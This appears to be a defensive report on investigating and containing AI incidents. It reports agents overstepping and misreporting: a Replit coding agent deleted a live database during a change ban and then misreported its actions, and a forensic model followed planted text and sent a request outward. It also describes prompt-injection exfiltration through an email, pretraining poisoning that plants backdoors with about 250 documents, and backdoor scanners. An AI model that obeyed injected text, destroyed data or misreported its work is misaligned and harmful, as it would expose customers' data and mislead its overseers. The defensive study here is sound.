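The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights and the vector database, which holds the embeddings that retrieval searches. But higher in the same table, it lists resetting memory and purging conversation history as ways to contain an incident. A responder who worked down the table would delete the evidence before reaching the instruction to copy it. The Coalition's sample playbook for poisoned retrieval also goes from cleaning the suspect entries to rebuilding the index without saving the old one. Its playbook for poisoned memory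 is better because analysts receive a snapshot before anyone deletes an entry.

Pausing the assistant or removing its email tool stops the harm and destroys very little evidence. The team can then make the copies, hash each one, and store the hashes on a system that neither the assistant nor its usual administrators can change. The team should also record who made each copy and when.

A hash taken after the incident can't reveal earlier tampering. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes outside the system while the agent works, so that an investigator can later hash the records again and compare the results. According to the paper, independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack found attempts to fake or alter transcript evidence. Early hashes could have exposed later changes to the hashed records, but they wouldn't have prevented the attempts.

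### Setting up a replay test

In a replay test, the team runs the recorded context many times with the suspect text and many times without it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* to rebuild publicly reported agent incidents, each with a matched control that lacked only the blamed cause.

1. The team copies the application to a machine that can't reach the real mail server or customer database. It uses the system prompt, tool definitions, model version and sampling settings from the trace.
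2. It replaces each tool with a harmless stand-in under the same name. "Export customers" returns a file of invented people, and "send email" records the message and reports success.
3. It writes down what will count as the act, such as an email with customer records to any outside address.
4. It checks the stand-ins with two short scripts. One exports and sends the records, which should count as the act, and the other only answers the supplier, which should not.
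5. It runs the request 40 times with the email as it arrived and 40 times with the hidden instruction removed, alternating between the two. If the provider changes the model halfway through, the change then affects both groups.
6. Ordinary software counts the acts from the stand-ins' records.

The team should keep the room rates in email 5310 and replace only the suspect instruction. Wang and colleagues handle injections this way, putting neutral text of the same length in the same position. The email was the assistant's whole task, so removing all of it would leave the assistant no reason to act. If the suspect text were one of several retrieved documents, the team could leave that document out.

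The stand-ins have to be realistic. Wang and colleagues avoided tool names that would give away the tested behaviour, and for destructive commands they used a real command shell in an isolated container, because an imitation could handle file paths differently. The replay also needs the same model that read the email, not one that the company keeps in-house for analysing logs.

### Working out the result

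Suppose the test gives these invented results.

| | Sent the records | Did not send them | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Without it | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split if the instruction made no difference. In that case, the 12 runs with a leak would be scattered at random among the 80. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that all 12 fall in the first group is:

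C(40, 12) / C(80, 12) ≈ 0.00009

The two-sided test also counts the opposite result, with all 12 in the second group, and gives a p-value of about 0.0002. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference. The size of the effect is less certain. The observed rate is 30% (12 of 40), with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%.

The assistant might sometimes leak records without the instruction, even though it leaked none in 40 runs. If its true leak rate were r, the chance of seeing no leak in 40 runs would be (1 − r)^40. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 7%, so the test can't rule out lower rates. Wang and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which would put the limit at about 9%.

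The same calculation shows how many runs a team needs for a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once.

| How often the attack works | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A single leak is not enough to establish a difference between the groups. With 40 runs in each group and no leaks in the second, five leaks in the first give a two-sided p-value of 0.055, and six give 0.026. An attack that works 5% of the time would produce six leaks in about 120 runs on average, so a team that suspects a rare effect should plan for at least 120 runs per group.

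If a team tests 20 harmless documents one at a time, with a 5% chance of a false positive for each, the chance of blaming at least one could be as high as 64%. Wang and colleagues correct their p-values for this. A team can also remove half the documents, see whether the act still occurs, and keep halving whichever half contains the cause, which reduces 16 documents to one in four rounds. It should then retest that document with fresh runs. Halving can fail if the act requires two documents together.

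### When the act does not recur

Wang and colleagues made 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models on them. The models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs when the blamed cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. One of the incidents involved a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database during a ban on changes. The researchers recreated the incident with software tests that used the live database, and the models wiped the records in about half the runs. In the control, the tests used a temporary database, and all 15 runs left the records intact.

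The method therefore also works for incidents without an attacker. This is useful because 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm in the researchers' collection involved no attacker. These incidents were publicly reported, so the proportion inside an average company may differ.

The five models repeated none of the harm in 51 of the 108 replications. Older or weaker models then reproduced the harm in 23 of those 51 without any change to the set-up. A company that tested last year's malicious email on this year's model could therefore wrongly conclude that the email did not cause the incident.

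The researchers reproduced another 16 cases after allowing more steps, restoring a missing detail of the product or making some other correction. In four of the injection attacks, for instance, the stolen data got out only because the product's interface automatically loaded an image from the agent's answer, so the leak would not have occurred in a replay without that interface.

| With the suspect text | Without it | What the result supports |
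|---|---|---|
| The act recurs | It never does | The text can cause the act |
| The act recurs | It recurs about as often | Something else in the context, settings or model is responsible |
| It never recurs | It never does | Undecided: the effect may be rare, the model may have changed, or the set-up may lack a detail |

### What a replay test cannot establish

A positive result shows that the instruction can make this assistant leak the records. Investigators still need the logs to show, through the matching address and the sequence of tool calls, that it leaked them on the night in question.

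The test also can't show who put the text there or whether they meant harm. If a colleague had written the same words for an innocent purpose, the result would still be 12 in 40.

The test also doesn't show that the text was the only cause. If the company ran the original email again without the assistant's export permission, it would also get 0 of 40. The excessive permission was therefore also a cause, and perhaps the easier one to fix. When Wang and colleagues examined 208 harmful runs, a single edit at the first harmful step removed the harm in 118 but wasn't enough in the other 90.

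### Tracing a poisoned store or memory

If the suspect text came from a document store or the agent's memory, the responder has to find out when it got there as well as what it did. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes poisoning and exploitation as two phases that usually happen in separate runs. If an attacker edits a document directly, the application's own logs contain only the exploitation phase.

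Suppose the hotel-booking company's assistant begins telling guests to confirm their bookings through an unfamiliar link. The link appears in the document store, on a page about late arrivals. The responder has to answer three questions. The last column of the table gives invented results.

| Question | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who put it there, and how? | Version history; upload and login records | A former contractor's account added the link on 3 June |
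| When did the assistant first retrieve it? | The earliest trace that contains the passage | 5 June |
| Which sessions read it? | Every trace with the passage's identifier or hash | 212 sessions, 61 of which gave a guest the link |

The use of the contractor's account means this may also be a conventional intrusion, so someone has to check how the login happened. The first retrieval shows when guests could first have seen the link, which may be well after the edit. The other 151 sessions still matter because retrieving the page may have caused some harm other than a repeated link.

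The responder should then check what those sessions wrote. In this example, four of them saved the link to the agent's memory, and 30 later sessions read it there without opening the page. Deleting the page would leave those memories in place. The search index may also still contain the original passage after the file is deleted. As Cai and colleagues note, memory can hold a summary instead of the original wording, so the responder should search by the identifier of the request that created each memory, not by the passage's hash.

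Sometimes the logs are not detailed enough to identify the poisoned document. In one of Cai and colleagues' cases, the research assistant GPT-Researcher gave a wrong answer on one task. The logs were enough to rule out an invented answer and manipulated web pages, which left a poisoned document store as the remaining explanation. But they didn't record the function call that had loaded the poisoned text. The program's source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content, and the logs narrowed these only to 1,518.

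Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that connects broad activities such as "retrieve from the document store" to the parts of the code that carry them out. An analyst using it found the right call in all eight incidents the team studied, across five applications. Once developers know the call, they can see where to add the missing log entry or, if the entry already exists, can use it to identify the poisoned file. Origin works only for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, so it doesn't cover agents that choose their own next step. Tracing is likely to be harder for those agents.

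### Checking a suspect model

A responder has reason to suspect the model when the act recurs in replay even though the full context, including memory, contains no hostile text. The usual first check is to compare the hash of the weights with the publisher's. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher computed the hash, but not that the publisher's version was clean. The check also covers only the files that the responder hashed. Many models load with additional files, such as a small set of extra weights for a particular task, and a change to one of those would not change the hash of the main weights. Customers of a hosted model usually can't make this check because they have no file to hash.

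The team can also run the same recorded requests on an earlier version of the model. If the old version leaks in 0 of 40 runs and the new one in 12 of 40, the update affected the leak rate. The update may have introduced a backdoor, but ordinary training also changes how readily a model follows stray instructions. If both versions leak equally often, a backdoor may have been introduced before either version.

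Ordinary performance tests are weak evidence of whether a model has a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and found that their average scores stayed within about 2.5% of those of clean counterparts. Scores on one test, TruthfulQA, which uses questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%. A shift like that is a reason to look further, but detecting it requires a clean version of the model, which a responder may not have.

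### How few documents a backdoor needs

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor through a model's training text, without touching the model's files. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many poisoned documents this takes (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

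The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the poisoned text was only 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their percentage when the team fine-tuned existing models.

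Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and the researchers don't know whether a more complex behaviour would need more documents. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. The study didn't test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant.

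Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined that question in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned only the initial training text, then used clean data in every later stage to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived, most strongly in the largest model, and general ability tests did not reveal it. In the main experiments, the poisoned text made up 0.1% of the total, roughly 240 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still showed some effect with a two-hundredth of the main experiments' amount, close to the size of the 250-document set.

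Neither study shows that anyone has done this to a commercial model, but they imply that even a reputable publisher could release a backdoored model without knowing it. The company using the model usually can't search its training data, so responders have to look for evidence in the model itself.

### Backdoor scanners

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose weights are available. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first gets the model to reproduce text it memorised in training. It then picks out suspicious fragments, scores them on three signs of a backdoor and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

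According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, by the calculation used for the replay test.

The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned text and reproducing it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests that assumption on a model with a different kind of backdoor, an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

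In a more direct search, Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) instead calculates a ranking from the model's weights without running it.

| Method | Reported result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
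| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 backdoored models found; 0 of 13 clean ones flagged | Access to the weights; a fixed trigger; memorised poison text |
| Hughes and colleagues' search | The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack | The defender knows which behaviour to look for, and the trigger is among the candidates |
| Khilar's ranking | Part of the trigger ranked first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Access to the weights; an attacker who doesn't know the method; tested on two small models |

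Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to the candidates in their search, which a responder can't do. A high score was also ambiguous. In one model, 97% of the random candidates produced the harmful behaviour, so the model was easy to manipulate with or without its backdoor. They conclude that a high-scoring candidate shows that the behaviour is possible but doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger.

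If a backdoor caused the incident, responders have an advantage over these researchers because the recorded context probably contains the trigger. The team can look for it by removing half of the context at a time, as with suspect documents, until the act stops. Suppose the assistant leaks records in 12 of 40 runs when the context contains a harmless-looking product code, and in none when a similar code replaces it. If an earlier version of the model leaks nothing with either code, a backdoor becomes a serious possibility, and the team has a specific finding to send to the model's publisher.

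### The model's own explanation

If the team asks the assistant why it sent the file, it will usually give a fluent answer, but the model generates that answer from whatever is in its context at that moment. It has no log of its earlier computation to consult. In a new session, it can only infer a reason from the transcript, as any other reader would, and asking 20 times may produce several different reasons.

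The attacker's text can also influence the answer. If email 5310 is still in the context and describes the transfer as an approved audit, the assistant may repeat that as its reason. Agents can even be wrong about what they did. Wang and colleagues ignored the agents' own reports when counting harm, partly because Replit's agent had misreported its actions.

A second model that reads the evidence can make the same kind of mistake. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes experiments in which a model examined a disk image (a copy of a computer's storage) on which researchers had left plain text. The text made the model relabel photographs it couldn't see, report a false error and send a request to an outside address. In the last case, the model recognised the planted note and reasoned about it, but still sent the request. These demonstrations used models running on local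 computers, so they don't show how often such an attack would work in a real laboratory.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is somewhat better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the investigator's question can't have shaped it. It may still leave out what influenced the output. Hughes and colleagues also cite work in which some tampered models revealed the tampering when questioned in the right way. Such an answer can provide a lead. If it points to a particular paragraph, the team can remove that paragraph and run the request another 40 times.

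## What the classification changes in containment, staffing and reporting

A replay test can take a day, and the hotel-booking assistant might send out more customer records in the meantime. Responders therefore have to choose their first step to contain the harm based on a provisional classification. *Responding to AI Incidents*, by two lawyers and a consultant (Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll), points out that a company has to deal with a problem whatever it calls it. But the label affects who responds, which plan they follow and which legal duties apply.

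| Incident | First step | Where the same step would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Isolate the infected computers from the network | After a prompt injection there is no infected computer, and an assistant on a provider's servers keeps running |
| Stolen AI key | Revoke the key | After an injection, the assistant gets the new key and reads the same email again |
| Indirect prompt injection | Disable the tool, or the connector to another service, that did the harm | A thief with a stolen key or password doesn't need the assistant's tools |
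| Poisoned document store | Quarantine the suspect documents | A backdoor is in the model's weights and stays there |
| Suspect model | Return to an earlier version | The earlier version reads the same emails and documents and may follow the same instructions |

A mixed incident needs two containment steps, and their order can matter. If an intruder edited a document through an employee's account, the team should lock the account before quarantining the document, because otherwise the intruder can add the same text again.

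The team may have to act while the classification is still "undecided". In the hotel case, it could change the database permissions so that the assistant's account can no longer export customer records. That would stop exports by a hijacked assistant, a malfunctioning one or a thief with the assistant's credentials, because all three need that permission. It wouldn't stop a thief who uses a different account, so someone still has to check the logins.

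### Containment by architecture

After an attack on an AI system, the right step also depends on what the application contains. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests different measures for four designs:

- *A model on its own:* check inputs, filter content and lower the temperature.
- *A model with memory:* reset the memory, isolate sessions and purge the conversation history.
- *A model with retrieval:* quarantine data sources and check what retrieval returns.
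- *An agent:* disable tools, tighten authorisation and check for excess permissions.

An agent with retrieval needs a combination of these. The team should copy the memory and history before clearing them.

Lowering the temperature is the weakest suggestion because it makes an attack that would probably succeed even more likely to succeed. Suppose the output depends on one choice between exporting the records and writing a polite reply. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. A 30% chance of export falls to about 16%, but a 70% chance rises to about 84%.

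The Coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection also bases the response on how the text arrived. If a user typed it, software suspends the session and a person reviews the prompts. If it came from retrieved content, software filters or re-ranks the documents. If it was in the agent's own configuration, the team takes the agent offline. Filtering or re-ranking would be too mild for the hotel company. A filter might remove email 5310 from the context next time, but the assistant could still export every customer when a reworded email got through.

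### Shutting the assistant down or removing one power

Switching the assistant off stops all harm done through it, including harm nobody has noticed yet. This makes sense when responders don't know which tools the attacker can use through the assistant, when the assistant can take irreversible actions such as paying invoices, or when hostile text may have spread through its memory.

Teams can remove one of an agent's tools and keep the rest of the service running. Without its email tool, the hotel assistant could still draft replies for staff to check and send. Meghnagi and colleagues want teams to be able to cut an agent off from a single connector within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. Developers have to build this control in advance, and the team has to practise using it.

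Removing the AI system's email tool blocks only one way of getting data out. EchoLeak used an image address and needed no email tool, so a draft that loads images could leak records in the same way. If the team instead removes the system's access to the customer list, the list is protected whichever route the attacker finds.

Meghnagi and colleagues also advise responders to ask both what the attacker did and what the attacker could have reached from the compromised session, including documents, tools and any other systems that trust the assistant's output. For instance, if the booking system automatically carries out changes that the assistant proposes, the attacker could still make changes through it after responders disable email.

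A team can make this choice with a rough calculation. Suppose a shutdown costs 4,000 dollars a night, removing the export right costs 1,500, and another leak would cost 200,000. The shutdown is worth the extra 2,500 dollars if it lowers the chance of another leak that night by more than 1.25 percentage points. A team that knows what the assistant can reach may be able to argue that the remaining risk is smaller than that, but a team that doesn't know should shut the assistant down.

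### Microsoft's three stages

Microsoft divides the response into three stages. Within the first hour, responders try to reduce the active harm by blocking known bad inputs, applying filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and use automation to extend the protection to related items, which may number in the thousands. They then fix the problem at its source, which can take longer because the first two stages have made it less urgent.

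The stages suit conventional incidents too, but the work in each one differs, as these two examples show.

| Stage | Injection at the hotel company | Stolen AI key |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Withdraw the export right; block the sender | Revoke the key; cap spending |
| Next 24 hours | Search all mailboxes, traces and memory entries for similar instructions; check other assistants that read the same mail | Review every call that used the key; look for other keys stored in the same place |
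| Source | Let the assistant look up only the booking it is working on | Switch to keys that expire; remove keys from program code |

Microsoft lists classifier updates and model adjustments as examples of a fix at the source. A company that rents its model can't adjust the weights itself, so its lasting fix will more often involve permissions and data. Microsoft doesn't report how often its responders meet the one-hour goal.

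### Why recovery ends with repeated testing

Responders can often confirm an ordinary software patch by repeating the input once, but confirming a fix to a language model takes many runs. In the replay test, 28 of the 40 runs with the hidden instruction looked safe without any fix.

Even the 299 clean runs needed to rule out a success rate above 1% would test only one wording of the attack. Bruder and colleagues warn that fixing the cause of one prompt injection doesn't necessarily prevent the next. The team could instead use 300 runs to test 30 wordings ten times each. That would cover more of what an attacker might try, but a wording that fails in all ten runs could still succeed up to 26% of the time.

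Meghnagi and colleagues note that a fix such as a new system prompt, guardrail or model version may also change behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. They recommend regression testing, which means rerunning a standing set of attacks and ordinary tasks after each change. For the hotel assistant, the ordinary tasks might be 200 old supplier emails with known correct replies. If the assistant avoids leaks by refusing to answer half of those emails, it isn't ready to return to service.

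Fixes that ordinary software can enforce need much less testing. If the database rejects every export from the assistant's account, a few tests can show that the rule works, because the database applies it regardless of what the email contains. This is a good reason to prefer a permission change to a better-worded system prompt where either would do.

Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage, with sustained monitoring under varied conditions. When attacks work only occasionally, a month without leaks proves little, so the team should count attempts, such as rejected exports, as well as leaks. It can also send the assistant test emails during the watch period. The Coalition for Secure AI advises restoring service in phases, with management approval at important steps.

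### Who has to take part

A security analyst can find an odd login or a suspicious tool call, but may not know whether the assistant was supposed to have that tool.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the assistant need to export customers, and what work stops if it can't? | The application's owner |
| Did the last change to the model or prompt affect this behaviour, and is the earlier version safe to restore? | A model engineer |
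| Did the hosted model change, and what do the server-side logs contain? | The provider |
| Do we have to report this, and may we keep the prompts as evidence? | A privacy lawyer |

Meghnagi and colleagues write that an AI incident could naturally belong to the security operations team, the AI platform team, the application's owner, or the privacy or legal office. They warn that nobody will respond if the company hasn't decided who does what. In the Coalition's example, the incident commander has the final say on taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, and the lawyers advise.

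An incident's class can guide who leads the response. Security staff are the obvious choice for a conventional intrusion. For a failure without an attacker, the application's owner may be better placed to lead, with a security analyst involved until the team has ruled out an intrusion. The Gartner analyst Craig Porter, in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* (2026), also wants HR and business owners to take part. HR matters most when an employee has given an AI assistant data it should not have had.

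Lawyers may need practice at responding very quickly. In a talk reported by ISC2, an association of security professionals, the adviser Matt Stamper said that legal and compliance teams may not be used to it. He also said that response teams tend to forget reporting deadlines and contractual notices, among other things. Responders who investigate misuse may have to read violent or exploitative material for days, and Microsoft recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers for them.

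A provider is hard to question at two in the morning if nobody has arranged it. The Coalition for Secure AI says that contracts must define each side's role in an incident. A customer could try to agree on the following:

- a contact who answers at any hour and can act on a security request
- which logs the provider keeps, for how long, and how quickly it will preserve and hand them over
- notice before the provider changes or retires a model version, and access to the old version for replay tests
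- a way to disable tools that run on the provider's side
- how soon the provider will report an incident of its own that affects the customer

Small customers may have to accept standard terms, but they can still check which of these the terms include and avoid giving an assistant powers they couldn't switch off themselves.

### How ready organisations are

ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know, 32% said an hour or less, and 7% said longer. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* adds that 12% had a documented, regularly tested process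 for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

The first figure measures what respondents know, and an auditor may not know about a switch that the engineers use every week. ISACA also sells training and credentials in AI risk, so it has an interest in finding a gap. The 12% is more worrying, because an untested shutdown process may not work during an incident.

### When the law requires a report

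Under European law, what a company has to report depends mostly on the effects of the incident, but it can also depend on whether there was an attacker. The table covers the main EU rules outside the AI Act.

| Law and who it binds | What triggers a report | First deadline | Does an attacker matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: organisations that decide how to use personal data | A personal-data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | No |
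| NIS2: larger organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others, actual or possible | 24 hours after becoming aware | Not for the duty, but the first warning covers suspected malice |
| DORA: financial firms | A major incident that affects critical services | 4 hours after rating it major, and at most 24 after becoming aware | Sometimes |
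| Cyber Resilience Act: makers of connected products | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours after becoming aware | Yes, for an exploited vulnerability |

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it. If the law applies to the hotel company, it would have to assess the leak the same way whether a thief, a hidden instruction or a mix-up between suppliers caused it. The company doesn't have to know the cause by the 72-hour reporting deadline, because Article 33 lets it supply information in phases. If the risk to the customers is high, it has to tell them as well.

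NIS2 is a directive, so the details depend on each country's law. Article 23 requires the early warning to indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The final report, due within a month of the fuller 72-hour notification, covers the likely root cause. The classification is therefore part of the report, even though it doesn't determine whether the organisation has to file one.

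Under DORA's detailed criteria, an incident that affects critical services is major if it involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data loss. Without such access, it has to cross at least two other thresholds, such as those for duration or the number of clients affected. Logging in with a stolen password easily meets the access criterion. It is less clear whether a prompt injection does, because the attacker never logs in, so a bank would need legal advice.

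The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence of a malicious actor, so a discovery by authorised testers doesn't count. The hotel company could owe a report if its assistant were part of an app that guests install. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* notes that software people use only through a browser is not itself a covered product.

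### Article 73 of the AI Act

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system has to tell the authorities about any serious incident, whether or not an attacker caused it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many used in hiring or credit scoring, and safety components of certain products, so an assistant that only answers suppliers' emails would normally not be covered.

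The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the rules on reporting serious AI incidents. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, then postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

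Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus doesn't postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is postponed. The most natural reading is that providers will not owe these reports until the classification rules apply to their systems. Meghnagi and colleagues describe the duty as an operational reality in 2026 but don't discuss the postponement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission has not published its final guidance on Article 73, so a provider with a borderline case should ask the regulator.

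Once the reporting duty applies, the provider generally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That is another reason to disable a tool before changing the model.

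Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### American rules

The United States has no single reporting law for AI incidents, so whether an ordinary company that uses an assistant must report one depends on the data involved and the company's industry. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that all 50 states have breach-notification laws. Many cover only certain data, such as a name together with a social security or bank account number. A leaked list of names and email addresses might be reportable under the GDPR but not under a given state's law.

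Three federal regimes can apply as well:

- *HIPAA*, for healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors: they have to notify patients of a breach of unsecured health information within 60 days of discovering it. An accidental disclosure can count.
- *The Safeguards Rule* under the financial privacy law GLBA, for lenders and other financial companies outside banking: they have 30 days to notify the Federal Trade Commission if someone acquires the unencrypted data of at least 500 customers without authorisation.
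- *CIRCIA*, for critical infrastructure: the 2022 statute sets a limit of 72 hours for substantial cyber incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, so companies need to check its status.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies only to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also covers frontier developers. A hotel company that only uses such a developer's model has no reporting duty under either law.

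Contracts can impose further deadlines. One customer's contract may require notice of any unauthorised disclosure, while another's may cover only "cyberattacks". Under the second, whether the company has to notify the customer could depend on whether an injection or a mix-up caused the disclosure.
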